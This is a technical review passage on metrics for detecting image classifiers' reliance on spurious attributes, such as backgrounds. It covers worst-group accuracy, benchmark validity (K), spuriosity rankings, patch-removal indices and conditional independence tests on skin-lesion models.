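Park and colleagues derive the same structure for neural networks under a simplified model with normally distributed features. A network turns each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and its last layer weighs those numbers to choose a class. Let S measure how strongly those weights respond to differences between backgrounds within a class, and C how strongly they respond to differences between classes on the same background. In the usual case, where conflicting images do worst, the theorem states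 that

worst-group error = Φ(½S − ½C)

A network can lower this error by relying less on the background or by getting better at recognising birds, so we can't tell from the error alone which happened.

Worst-group accuracy is also harder to interpret when one class is more difficult to recognise than the other. The table below compares the toy classifier with two others that ignore the background. One is weak at recognising all birds (m = 0.8). The other is equally weak on waterbirds but good at landbirds (m = 2). The last column assumes equal numbers of images in all four groups.

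| Classifier | Worst-group accuracy | Within-class gap | Average-to-worst gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy classifier, uses the background | 84.1% | 13.6 points | 6.8 points |
| Weak on all birds, ignores the background | 78.8% | 0 | 0 |
| Weak on waterbirds only, ignores the background | 78.8% | 0 | 9.5 points |

The only classifier that relies on the background ranks first on worst-group accuracy. It also ranks above a classifier that doesn't rely on the background when they are compared by average-to-worst gap, because that gap includes differences between classes. Only the within-class gap correctly identifies it as the classifier that relies on the background.

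The same reversal occurs with real models. *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition* (2025) gives group accuracies for four versions of CLIP on Waterbirds. One has a worst-group accuracy of 50.9% and within-class gaps of about 35 points for waterbirds and 32 for landbirds. Another has smaller gaps, about 28 and 25 points, but a lower worst-group accuracy of 41.3%. It recognises waterbirds poorly even on water, with 68.9% accuracy compared with 86.0% for the first version.

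Worst-group accuracy can still track reliance when the task and the type of network stay the same. In *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025), standard training reached a worst-group accuracy of 64.9% when 95% of the training birds had the usual background, but only 46.4% when all of them did. The bird-recognition task was the same, so the stronger pairing between bird and background probably caused the drop.

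The within-class gap also depends on skill, but this dependence matches the definition of reliance more closely. If m rises to 3 while b stays at 0.5, the toy classifier's gap shrinks from 13.6 points to 0.6. The background contributes as much evidence as before, but the bird's evidence is now so strong that the background rarely changes the answer.

### Benchmarks that disagree

Researchers mostly use worst-group accuracy to compare training methods that are supposed to reduce reliance on spurious attributes. If the metric measured how well methods do this, a method that scored well on one dataset should tend to score well on others. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) checked this using published results from *Change is Hard* (2023), which compared 22 methods.

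The methods' rankings often differed between datasets. Scores on Waterbirds were only mildly correlated with scores on CelebA, and were negatively correlated with scores on NICO++, a collection of images of objects, plants and animals in settings such as grass, rock or dim light. DFR, the best method on Waterbirds, was the second worst on NICO++. The scores on these two datasets had similar spreads, with standard deviations of 6.2 and 5.8 points, so the disagreement wasn't due to every method reaching the top of the scale on one of them.

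#### Three criteria for a valid benchmark

Bell and colleagues propose three conditions for a useful benchmark. The first, ERM failure, is that empirical risk minimization (ERM), the standard training that minimizes average error, should produce unequal accuracy across groups, since otherwise there is no problem to fix. The second, discriminative power, is that different methods should get different worst-group accuracies. They measure the first by the standard deviation of accuracy across groups, and the second by the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods.

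The third condition, convergent validity, is that a benchmark should agree with benchmarks that measure similar things and disagree with those that don't. Judging similarity requires a number for how much harder a spurious attribute makes a task. Mutual information, a common choice, measures only how closely class and attribute go together in the labels. Replacing every background with random noise therefore leaves it unchanged, even though a network can no longer use the background.

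#### The statistic K

Their alternative, K, compares two networks of the same design on the test images of the worst group:

K = log [ P(Y | X, M_RW) / P(Y | X, M_ERM) ]

Here X is the worst group's images and Y is their true classes. M_ERM is a network with standard training. M_RW is a network trained with each image weighted by the size of the training set divided by the size of the image's group. In Waterbirds, each of the 56 waterbirds on land gets a weight of 4,795 ÷ 56, or about 86, so misclassifying them adds much more to the training loss. P is the probability a network gives to the true classes. K is high when M_RW does much better than M_ERM on the worst group, and near zero when reweighting, which discourages use of the attribute, makes little difference.

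Bell and colleagues checked K on altered datasets:

- Strengthening the link between class and attribute raised K on both Waterbirds and CelebA.
- Adding noise to the backgrounds lowered K, and adding noise to the birds raised it.
- Replacing the backgrounds with plain grey also lowered K.
- Randomly changing the attribute labels made K less able to detect the correlation.

K fell when the backgrounds were grey and carried no information, even though the groups were as small as before. The benefit of reweighting therefore cannot come only from giving more weight to a small group. K changed little when Sagawa and colleagues' worst-group training replaced reweighting, and the two versions of K had a correlation of 0.97. With other learning rates and batch sizes, the correlation with the original values stayed above 0.9.

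#### Which benchmarks failed

Bell and colleagues scored a benchmark's convergent validity by how quickly its agreement with other benchmarks falls as the difference in K between them grows. A higher score is better. They also built two benchmarks as checks. Citybirds is Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds, so it should behave like the original. Animals vs. Plants (AvP) uses photographs from Asia and Europe, and the region is so hard to recognise that a network can hardly exploit it.

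| Benchmark | K | Spread across groups | Spread across methods | Convergent validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.57 | 11.01 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs, indoors or outdoors) | 0.18 | 9.84 | 2.95 | 0.15 |
| ImageNetBG (objects and their backgrounds) | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |
| AvP | 0.22 | 6.47 | 2.96 | −0.01 |
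| MultiNLI (pairs of sentences) | −0.15 | 10.81 | 10.89 | −0.04 |

ImageNetBG failed all three criteria. AvP and MultiNLI met the first two but failed on convergent validity.

These verdicts differ in strength. The version of ImageNetBG that Bell and colleagues used has no attribute labels, so methods that need groups had to use the classes instead. Its failure therefore applies to that use of the dataset, and other tests with the same images may work. Bell and colleagues note that values of K from image and language networks are not comparable, so there is little to compare MultiNLI, a text benchmark, with. Waterbirds and Citybirds may have scored highest partly because one is a copy of the other. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) has since applied tests of agreement and disagreement to 56 benchmarks of AI capability and safety.

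K helps explain the conflict between Waterbirds and NICO++. On NICO++, K is −0.47, which means that discouraging use of the attribute lowered worst-group accuracy. Even the best method reached a worst-group accuracy of only 37.8%, and the low K suggests that reliance on the setting isn't the main reason. Low worst-group accuracy on such a dataset is therefore weak evidence that a classifier relies on the attribute.

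Bell and colleagues suggest that developers with a new dataset compute its K and choose the method that did best on the valid benchmark with the closest K. In their test, this gave the best result, or tied for it, on five of eight datasets, sometimes by a fraction of a point. K describes a dataset and a network design, so it doesn't measure how much a particular trained classifier relies on an attribute. Bell and colleagues also argue that nobody should use CelebA as a benchmark, because its binary gender labels, assigned by outside annotators, can harm people they don't fit.

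### Defences and alternatives

Worst-group accuracy remains common. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) uses it as the main metric for four of its five datasets, including Waterbirds and CelebA. *Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) defends the related practice of reporting accuracy on conflicting images. A network can do well on aligned images by learning only the spurious attribute, which can also raise any average that includes those images.

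*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) prefers the plain average of the group accuracies because it doesn't require assuming which group matters most. The average is a reasonable way to judge performance across groups, but it is even further from measuring reliance than worst-group accuracy is. The toy classifier's average is 90.9%, and a classifier that ignores the background but is slightly worse at recognising birds can get the same score.

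Reporting both aligned and conflicting accuracy is more informative than reporting only one of them. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) reports accuracy on aligned images alongside worst-group accuracy to check that a correction doesn't cause errors on images the classifier already got right. Reporting both also shows when the within-class gap has shrunk because the classifier makes more mistakes on aligned images.

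Worst-group accuracy also misses some kinds of harm. *Change is Hard* points out that it measures recall, the share of a group's images that get their correct label, but not precision, the share of images given a label that belong to that class. Across methods, higher worst-group accuracy went with lower worst-case precision. For example, a hair-colour classifier could find more of the few blond men by labelling many dark-haired men blond.

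Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, question the assumption that a good model should be equally accurate on every subgroup. They prove that even the best possible predictor will generally perform unequally when the subgroups' data differ. For instance, if images of the same class look different across subgroups, its error rates within that class may differ too. They recommend still comparing groups, but with explicit assumptions about what causes the differences. A tester can then reweight the data so that subgroups match on a variable that might explain the gap, or test whether predictions still depend on the subgroup after accounting for that variable.

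## Ranking images by how strongly the attribute is present

Computing worst-group accuracy requires labeling every test image for whether the attribute is present. Few large datasets have such labels, and many attributes vary in degree. For example, the water behind an otter may fill the picture or appear only as a strip at the edge. Ranking methods instead automatically score each image for how strongly the attribute is present, then sort the images by score.

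*Spuriosity Rankings* argues for sorting existing images by how strongly the attribute is present. Most photographs of otters show water, but a large dataset such as ImageNet also contains some otters on land, and a tester can find them by sorting, without new photographs or synthetic ones. Sorting also avoids adding noise to the background, an older test that the paper criticises for creating images unlike any the classifier would normally process.

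### Finding the cues inside a network

The method searches for cues in a reference network, separate from the classifiers under test. Its last layer computes the score for each class as a weighted sum of the activations of the neurons before it. A neuron's average contribution to a class is therefore its weight for that class multiplied by its average activation on images of that class. The method keeps the five neurons that contribute most to each class.

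The reference network is an adversarially trained ResNet50, meaning it was trained on images altered slightly to make it fail. Such networks tend to have neurons that respond to patterns people can recognise. For each neuron, five paid workers looked at the five images of the class that activated it most, heatmaps of where it responded, and versions of the images altered to activate it more. If most workers thought the neuron responded to the background or to a separate object, it counted as spurious for that class. Some votes were close, such as one on a neuron for the Alpine ibex, where three workers thought it responded to something other than the animal, such as the mountains behind it, and two thought it responded to the ibex.

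Each label applies to a pair of one neuron and one class. For example, one neuron that responds to flowers is core for "daisy" but spurious for "monarch butterfly". Five neurons for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes gave 5,000 pairs, and 630 of them, across 357 classes, were spurious. The other 643 classes may still have spurious cues, because the search covered only five neurons per class in one network.

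In a second study, workers looked at the 20% of a class's images that activated a neuron most and checked whether the neuron responded to the same thing in all of them. It did for 95.3% of the class-neuron pairs. This supports the top of the rankings, but the evidence that the cue is missing from the lowest-ranked images comes from looking at examples.

For a new dataset, only the last layer of the reference network needs retraining. On Waterbirds, this approach revealed neurons that respond only to the background, and the lowest-ranked waterbirds were on land. On CelebA, it suggested that a hair-colour classifier could use skin colour.

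### From activations to a gap

The spuriosity of an image x of class c is the average standardised activation of that class's spurious neurons:

spuriosity(x) = (1/|S(c)|) Σ (r_i(x) − μ_ic) / σ_ic

Here S(c) is the set of spurious neurons for class c, |S(c)| is the number of neurons in it, and the sum runs over each neuron i in the set. The term r_i(x) is the activation of neuron i on image x, and μ_ic and σ_ic are the mean and standard deviation of that neuron's activation over all images of class c. Standardising prevents a neuron with large activations from dominating the average.

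Suppose the otter class has two spurious neurons. One responds to water and has mean 4 and standard deviation 2. The other responds to reeds and has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.25.

| Photograph | Water activation | Reeds activation | Standardised values | Spuriosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Otter swimming among reeds | 8 | 0.75 | 2 and 1 | 1.5 |
| Otter on a riverbank | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 and 0 | 0.25 |
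| Otter on straw in a zoo | 1 | 0.25 | −1.5 and −1 | −1.25 |

The swimming otter ranks first and the zoo otter last. The spurious gap compares the k images at each end:

spurious gap = accuracy on the k highest-spuriosity images − accuracy on the k lowest

With k = 1, a classifier that recognises the swimming otter but not the zoo otter has a gap of 100 points, so a useful estimate needs more images. With k = 10, a classifier that gets nine of the top ten images right and seven of the bottom ten has a gap of 20 points.

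For the toy classifier, a perfect ranking of waterbirds puts only water backgrounds at the top and only land backgrounds at the bottom. The expected gap is then 13.6 points, the same as the within-class gap. If one in ten images at each end has the wrong background, the expected gap falls to 10.9 points. A poor ranking therefore makes reliance look smaller than it is, provided the misplaced images are otherwise ordinary.

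### Gaps in 89 models

*Spuriosity Rankings* computed the gap for 89 models on the 357 classes, using the ten highest and ten lowest of the roughly 50 validation images in each class. Every model did worse on the low-spuriosity images, by 10 to 30 points on average. Low-ranked images may also be harder for other reasons, and with only ten images at each end, the gap for any single class is noisy.

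Across models, accuracy on high-spuriosity images was strongly correlated with accuracy on low-spuriosity images. CLIP without further training did better on low-spuriosity images than this correlation predicts, and adversarially trained networks did worse. Other research had found the same pattern with different robustness tests, which gives some support to the metric.

The variance of the gap across classes, averaged over models, was 3.1 times its variance across models, averaged over classes. Classes with large gaps in one model also tended to have large gaps in others. The main text gives the average correlation between two models as r = 0.69, but an appendix gives it as r² = 0.69, which would make r about 0.83. The value r = 0.69 is more likely to be right, because the full correlation matrix lists values of r and is reported with the same average.

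The rankings can also be used to reduce the gap. The researchers retrained only the last layer of five networks on the 100 lowest-spuriosity training images of each class. The gap fell below 5 points, while overall accuracy fell by 1 to 3 points. Training stopped once the gap was that small, so the final gap partly reflects the stopping rule. Comparisons with other training images are more informative. Training on random images did not close the gap, and training on images the network had misclassified reduced it much less and lowered accuracy more. Difficulty alone therefore doesn't explain why low-spuriosity images help.

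### Classes where the cue lowers accuracy

In 15.7% of the classes, about 56 of the 357, the models were more accurate when the cue was weak. The largest reported drop was for "car wheel", whose spurious cue is the metal body of a car. Accuracy was 54.2 points lower on the high-spuriosity images than on the low-spuriosity ones.

*Spuriosity Rankings* calls the cause spurious feature collision. A car body often appears with car wheels, but it is core evidence for ImageNet's various car classes. Suppose it adds 1 to the score for "car wheel" and 3 to the score for "sports car". The classifier then uses the car body as evidence for a wheel, but also becomes more likely to answer "sports car". Such collisions could be common, since 63.8% of the spurious features were core for another class.

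The sign of the gap shows the cue's net association with accuracy, which can differ from its effect on the class score. A gap near zero is ambiguous because the cue may raise the scores of two competing classes by similar amounts. Positive and negative gaps cancel out in an average over classes, so it helps to look at the gap for each class first.

Some negative gaps also come from the labels. ImageNet gives each image only one label, but a later relabelling project, ReaL, recorded every class that appears in each validation image. Overall, 14% of images contained several objects. In the five classes with the most negative gaps, 80% of the top tenth by spuriosity contained several objects, compared with 8% of the bottom tenth (roughly 20 and 2 of 25 images, given about 50 images per class). Many of the "mistakes" in these classes may correctly name another object in the picture, so a strongly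 negative gap is a good reason to check the labels before drawing conclusions about the classifier.

### Ranking by a description in words

Someone who already suspects a cue doesn't need to search for neurons. *Spuriosity Rankings* proposes a variant that sorts images by their similarity to a text description in CLIP, which represents images and text as vectors in a shared space. Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, explain how to build such a ranking. They insert a phrase such as "in a tree" into several templates, such as "a photo of …", and average the resulting text vectors into one vector t. The score of an image with vector v is the cosine of the angle between the two:

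score = (t · v) / (|t| |v|)

Other image networks can use the same text vectors once a linear map takes their features into CLIP's space. When Moayeri and colleagues searched for "red food", American lobster was among the highest-scoring classes. Within that class, images of uncooked lobsters scored lowest.

Moayeri and colleagues tested the scores on RIVAL10, a set of images with attribute labels. The area under the curve was 0.8, so an image with the attribute scored higher than one without it about 80% of the time. However, measuring a spurious gap requires ranking images correctly within a single class, which is harder if the score partly reflects the class.

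*Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) compared CLIP's scores for images of the same class with and without an attribute. On photographs of birds and of monuments, the average scores for the two groups were almost identical. In 40–50% of cases, CLIP failed to give the image with the attribute a higher score, compared with 50% for random guessing. CLIP seems to have recognised the class and given high scores to attributes that usually go with it, even when they were absent.

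To see how much this matters for the toy classifier, assume that half the waterbirds are on water, that the text scores are normally distributed with the same spread on both backgrounds, and that the tester compares the top and bottom fifths.

| Chance that an image with water outscores one without | Expected spurious gap |
|---|---|
| 100% | 13.6 points |
| 80% | 9.8 points |
| 60% | 3.4 points |
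| 50% | 0 points |

The classifier relies on water equally in every row. A small gap is therefore weak evidence against reliance unless the tester has checked the ranking. Even a classifier that ignores water will show a gap if the score for "water" is higher for typical, clearly visible waterbirds, because the top images will then be easier to classify.

*SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe et al., 2025) replaces the text score with an object detector that accepts written labels. An image's score for "road" is the detector's highest confidence for any road it finds, or zero if it finds none. When people checked the highest- and lowest-ranked images, their judgments of whether the cue was present matched the detector's 93% of the time on COCO and 90% on ImageNet. The detector is less suitable for cues that aren't distinct objects, such as sunlight, so the method filters them out.

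Hosseini and colleagues applied their rankings to models that answer questions about images. On COCO, GPT-4o-mini recognised objects 88.0% of the time when the strongest cue was present and 67.6% when it was absent, while Qwen3.5 fell from 96.9% to 86.4%. The strongest cue for each object is the one with the largest gap among as many as 32 candidates. Picking the largest of many noisy gaps tends to overstate its size, so someone testing a single cue chosen in advance will probably find a smaller gap.

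They also measured a gap on images without the object, which shows whether the cue alone prompts a false "yes". For example, bird feeders made the model LLaVA more likely to report a bird. Across the five models, false reports on COCO were at least five times as common when the strongest cue was present.

*ConceptScope* (2025) chooses cues automatically by splitting image representations into separate concepts and flagging those that are unusually strong in a class. The flags describe the data, so one still has to test whether a classifier relies on a flagged concept.

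### Testing the rankings themselves

If a ranking is wrong, the gap computed from it is wrong too. In *Sebra*, Kappiyath, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2025) tested rankings on datasets with two known spurious attributes. In one of these, UrbanCars, city cars usually appear against city backgrounds and next to objects such as fire hydrants. The correct order starts with images where both attributes match the class, then those where only the stronger one matches, then only the weaker one, then neither.

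They compared each ranking with this order using Kendall's tau. Leaving ties aside, the formula is

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

A ranking that swapped the riverbank otter and the zoo otter would have two pairs right and one wrong, so τ would be 1/3.

To evaluate a ranking on datasets without attribute labels, Kappiyath and colleagues trained one network on the highest-ranked images and another on the lowest-ranked ones. If the ranking is good, the first network should be much less accurate than the second on a test set without the spurious pairing. They measured this difference, called performance disparity, on BAR, a set of photographs of actions that usually happen in particular places.

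| Ranking | UrbanCars (τ) | CelebA (τ) | BAR (performance disparity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.02 | −0.01 | 0.25 points |
| Order learned in standard training | 0.12 | 0.14 | 4.55 points |
| *Spuriosity Rankings* | 0.40 | 0.38 | 28.88 points |
| *Sebra* | 0.85 | 0.69 | 32.32 points |

The neuron-based rankings were far better than chance but put many images in the wrong order. Kappiyath and colleagues suggest this is because a background consists of many things, such as sky, terrain and lighting, which activate different neurons. The few neurons that people inspect respond to only some of these things. On BAR, however, the neuron-based ranking came close to Sebra's.

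Sebra needs no human labels. It assumes that a network learns images with strong spurious cues first, and ranks images by when the network learns them. Once the network gives an image's true class a high enough probability (0.75 on UrbanCars), Sebra adds the image to the ranking and removes it from training. The network then has to learn the remaining images from other cues.

This ranking works well for finding images to retrain on, but it is a poor basis for measuring a spurious gap. It orders images from easy to hard by construction, so almost any classifier would do better at the top, including one that ignores the cue. Mislabelled images also end up at the bottom. The ranking doesn't identify which attribute made an image easy, so it can't be used to measure the gap for an attribute named in advance.

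### Does the data matter more than the training method?

*Spuriosity Rankings* concludes from the similar gaps across models that spurious reliance depends far more on the training data than on the training method. The researchers also greyed out, blurred or scrambled the image regions that activated the neuron in each of the 5,000 neuron–class pairs. The resulting accuracy losses in two networks of different designs correlated at 0.72.

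These correlations show that models tend to have trouble with the same classes, but not that their gaps are similar in size. If one model's gap were half as large as another's in every class, the correlation would still be 1. Across the 89 models, the average gap ranged from about 10 to 30 points.

Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2026) found in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* that the training method matters substantially. They studied three networks with the same design, ViT-B/16, which divides an image into 196 square patches. One was trained on labelled images. The other two were first trained without labels, each by a different method: DINO, in which one network learns to match another's output, and MAE, in which a network fills in missing parts of images.

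Kang and colleagues removed one patch at a time and recorded how much the probability of the true class fell. They then compared patches outside the box that annotators had drawn around the object with those inside it:

maximum index = largest fall from a patch outside the box / largest fall from a patch inside it

average index = average fall outside the box / average fall inside it

A value above 1 means that the surroundings influenced the prediction more than the object did. On 26,317 ImageNet photographs that all three networks classified correctly, the averages were:

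| Index | Labelled training | DINO | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.68 |
| Average | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.61 |

Both indices were almost twice as high for MAE as for DINO. On photographs that at least one network got wrong, the differences were smaller, and the maximum indices were 0.94, 0.83 and 0.84.

In the same study, "ping-pong ball", "puck" and "space bar" had the three highest maximum indices among correctly classified images in all three networks. The data may therefore largely determine which classes are affected, while the training method changes how strongly they are affected. A developer can use one model's gaps to choose which classes to check in another, but needs to measure the new model to know the size of its gaps.

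An earlier noise test supports the same conclusion. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) reports that noise on one background feature lowered accuracy on loggerhead turtles by 73.8 points for a ResNet-50 but by 30.8 for a vision transformer. This evidence is weaker because the two networks may differ in how well they tolerate noise in general.

A high patch index can reflect the annotation as well as the network, because a ping-pong ball may fill only one patch and some boxes cover only part of the object. Removing one patch of a lake leaves the rest visible, which could make a network's reliance on water look small. The indices also combine everything outside the box, from people to watermarks, so they can't isolate reliance on a single named attribute.

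## Testing whether predictions depend on the attribute once the class is known

Some attributes are hard to edit. Dermatologists look at how symmetrical a mole is, for example, but making a symmetrical mole lopsided also changes its area, border and average colour, and there are many ways to do it. *Determining the Relevance of Features for Deep Neural Networks* (Reimers, Runge and Denzler, 2020) proposes a test that works for such attributes because it uses only unedited images. The test requires each image's true class, the value of the attribute and the classifier's output.

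A classifier's output can correlate with an attribute it ignores, because both follow the true class. Suppose there are equal numbers of waterbirds and landbirds, and 95% of each class are on their usual background. A classifier that ignores the background and labels 93.3% of each class correctly would answer "waterbird" for 89% of the images with water and 11% of those without. But among waterbirds alone, it would give that answer 93.3% of the time on both backgrounds. Reimers and colleagues therefore hold the class fixed and test whether any link between attribute and output remains.

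### The causal graph behind the test

Their causal graph starts with the true class, which influences the training set, the attribute in a test image and the image's other features. The training set determines the classifier's weights, and the weights and the other features determine the output. The open question is whether the attribute also directly affects the output.

To test whether a classifier relies on an attribute, Reimers and colleagues use a principle from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. If two quantities are statistically dependent, then either one causes the other or some third quantity causes both. The classifier computes its output after the image exists, so the output cannot cause the attribute. In the causal graph, only the true class can influence both, and holding the class fixed removes that influence. If the attribute and the output are still dependent, the attribute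 must influence the output.

Write A for the attribute, Y for the true class and Ŷ for the output. The test starts from the hypothesis that A and Ŷ are independent within each class:

P(A, Ŷ | Y) = P(A | Y) × P(Ŷ | Y)

It then calculates a p-value, the probability of seeing a link at least as strong as the observed one if this hypothesis were true. A small p-value leads the tester to reject the hypothesis. That shows that the classifier uses the attribute if four assumptions hold:

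- The true class is the only common cause of the attribute and the output.
- The image's other features are independent of the attribute within each class.
- The test images are separate from the training images.
- The test rarely rejects independence when it is true.

Reimers and colleagues build in the second assumption by defining the "other features" as all those independent of the attribute. Anything related to the attribute then counts as part of it. The test also cannot distinguish an attribute from a reversible transformation of it, such as a length from its logarithm.

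### A worked example within one class

Suppose the toy classifier, which does use the background, labels 1,000 waterbirds, 950 of them on water.

| Background | Answer "waterbird" | Answer "landbird" | Share "waterbird" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 928 | 22 | 97.7% |
| Land | 42 | 8 | 84.0% |

If background and answer were independent, we would expect 1.5 of the 30 "landbird" answers to fall on land backgrounds, but 8 do. To see how unusual this is, a tester can shuffle the answers among the 1,000 waterbirds many times. Fewer than one shuffle in 10,000 would put 8 or more "landbird" answers on land, so we reject independence.

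With a yes-or-no attribute and two classes, this tests whether the within-class gap differs from zero. The general method also handles attributes with many values, such as a patient's age, and can use the classifier's score instead of its final answer. As with gradual edits, significance doesn't measure how much the classifier relies on the attribute, because ten times as many images with the same percentages would give a far smaller p-value.

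The attribute also has to vary within the class. If all 1,000 waterbirds were on water, the test would miss even a strong reliance on water, because there would be no waterbirds on land to compare them with.

### How the tests detect dependence

Partial correlation is the simplest test. The tester subtracts the class average from each attribute value and each output, then correlates the two sets of differences. The squared correlation is the share of the output's within-class variation that a linear relationship with the attribute explains. The result is easy to interpret, but the test can miss curved relationships, such as a score that is high for both very young and very old patients.

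Kernel tests can detect curved relationships by comparing images in pairs. A kernel converts the difference between two attribute values, a and a′, into a similarity between 0 and 1:

k(a, a′) = exp(−(a − a′)² / 2σ²)

A second kernel measures how similar the outputs are for each pair of images. If images with similar attribute values also tend to have similar outputs, the attribute and the output are dependent. The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) combines the similarities for all pairs into one number, which depends on the kernel width σ. Because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of images, HSIC is slow on large datasets. RCoT is a faster test that approximates the kernels with a small number of random functions.

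A third kind of test estimates conditional mutual information, which is how much the attribute reduces uncertainty about the output once the class is known:

I(A; Ŷ | Y) = H(A, Y) + H(Ŷ, Y) − H(A, Ŷ, Y) − H(Y)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The result is zero exactly when A and Ŷ are independent given the class. The nearest-neighbour version estimates the entropies from each data point's distances to its closest neighbours.

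Penzel, Reimers and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Neural Network Training on a Feature Level using Conditional Independence*, run three tests (one HSIC-type test, RCoT and the nearest-neighbour test) and use the majority result, because each test can fail on some distributions and they don't know how their data are distributed. For a network that distinguishes handwritten threes from eights, the nearest-neighbour test flagged nearly all of 20 attributes throughout training. The other two tests flagged fewer, so the majority vote removed many probable false positives.

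The vote also worked in an experiment with a known answer. Each input was a list of 100 numbers, and only the first and last mattered for the class. Early in training, the majority flagged 26 of the numbers. From the 45th round of training, it flagged only the two that mattered. However, the numbers were almost all independent of one another, which is rarely true of attributes in photographs.

### Boxes, sparrows and everyday objects

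Reimers and colleagues first checked the method on noisy images of a box or a cross. Seven small pixel patterns appeared in every box and in no cross, and the network was built so that it could detect only one of them. All seven had squared correlations of at least 0.978 with the network's output. Within each class, noise made the patterns stronger in some images than in others. Partial correlation identified the pattern the network had learned, with a p-value that rounded to 0.000, while the other six had p-values from 0.384 to 0.980. Reimers (2023) notes in *Understanding Deep Learning* that such checks are possible only for shallow classifiers. For deep networks, one can judge only whether the results are plausible.

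Reimers and colleagues tested two networks, ML-GCN and SRN, that detect 80 kinds of object in COCO photographs. An object's area was linked to the detection score for 73 kinds in ML-GCN and 69 in SRN. Vertical position was linked to the score for 51 and 54 kinds, and horizontal position for only 10 and 16. The low count for horizontal position is expected in ML-GCN, because its training included randomly mirrored images. Reimers and colleagues prefer ML-GCN because its detections depend on position for fewer kinds of object. However, a weak link adds as much to these counts as a strong one.

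They also tested a classifier that distinguishes white-crowned from white-throated sparrows. Its output had no significant link to the area or colour of the yellow patches near the eyes or of the white throat markings, with p-values from 0.330 to 0.446. They conclude that the classifier doesn't use these markings. This is weak evidence because they had only 120 images, and because holding the species fixed removes most of the variation in the markings that distinguish the two species.

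### Which attributes skin-lesion classifiers use

The largest application, *Conditional dependence tests reveal the usage of ABCD rule features* (Reimers, Penzel and colleagues, 2021), tests whether skin cancer classifiers use the attributes that dermatologists look for: asymmetry, border, colour and dermoscopic structures (patterns such as streaks and globules). It also tests four attributes that the classifiers should not use: the patient's age, sex and skin colour, and the coloured patches next to some harmless moles.

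They trained nine models to detect melanoma and six to detect seborrheic keratosis, a harmless growth. They also trained an ensemble of five networks that scores eight kinds of lesion, for 23 outputs in total. Most tests used HAM10000, a collection of 10,015 skin images. For each attribute and output, they ran partial correlation, HSIC and a test based on decision trees. They counted an attribute as used if at least two of the three tests were significant at the 1% level. The table gives the number of outputs that met this criterion for each attribute.

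| Attribute | Melanoma models (of 9) | Keratosis models (of 6) | Ensemble outputs (of 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetry | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Border | 9 | 0 | 6 |
| Number of colours | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Dermoscopic structures | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Age | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| Sex | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Skin colour | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Coloured patches | 9 | 5 | 8 |

These counts come from the study's individual test results. For dermoscopic structures, the study's text gives slightly higher counts of one melanoma model and four keratosis models.

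As a control, the study included four attributes with little or no medical information, such as the lesion's orientation and the image's number in the archive. For three of the 92 combinations of control attribute and output, most tests were significant, although the text gives the number as two. All three involved the ensemble. Its training data included HAM10000, so it had probably been trained on many of the test images, which would violate the third assumption.

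The asymmetry result is less certain than "nine of nine" suggests, because the 2020 paper had found the opposite pattern when it used RCoT to test the same type of classifier on different images. There, symmetry was linked to the keratosis score (p = 0.022) but not to the melanoma score (p = 0.632). The studies differed in their images, tests and significance levels, any of which could explain the reversal.

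The three tests also disagreed within the 2021 study. For dermoscopic structures, HSIC was significant for 20 of the 23 outputs and partial correlation for only four. Reimers and colleagues suggest that this is because lesions with many structures are harder to classify but don't look more like any particular class. Another possible reason is that the study subtracted class averages and then shuffled all the values, apparently across classes. *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018) shows how tests on differences from an average can go wrong. If the attribute and the output both vary more in one class than in another, large deviations in the two will tend to occur together, even if the attribute and output are independent within each class. Shuffling only within classes, as Penzel and colleagues later did, avoids this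 problem.

The result for coloured patches has better support. The patches appeared only in images of harmless moles in children, so the test alone cannot show whether a classifier responds to the patch or to something else about those photographs. But training on such data can cause reliance on the patch itself, as Penzel and Denzler showed for other networks by blending patches into melanoma pictures.

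In *Investigating the ABCDE Rule in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Bolelli, Lumetti and colleagues dispute the claims of bias in skin-lesion research. They found that two networks still classified lesions satisfactorily after some medically important features were removed. This shows that a network can classify lesions without a particular feature, but another network may still use that feature when it is available.

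### When another attribute accompanies the named one

Penzel and colleagues later trained two networks to detect melanoma and found that the predictions of both depended on the image's number in the archive. The number isn't visible in the image, so neither network could have read it. Images from the same source have consecutive numbers, so the networks had probably responded to something that differed between sources, such as the camera or the lighting.

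The same problem can occur with any attribute. Suppose a classifier ignores water but uses reeds, which are more common near water. In the table below, it labels 200 waterbirds, and each cell gives the number it classifies correctly.

| Background | With reeds | Without reeds | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 76 of 80 (95%) | 15 of 20 (75%) | 91 of 100 (91%) |
| Land | 19 of 20 (95%) | 60 of 80 (75%) | 79 of 100 (79%) |

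Accuracy is 12 points higher on images with water, so with enough images any good test will detect that water and the answer are dependent within the class. Yet adding water without adding reeds wouldn't change the answer. The second assumption is false here because reeds and water tend to appear together. Taking the majority result of three tests doesn't help, since the dependence is real and all three should detect it.

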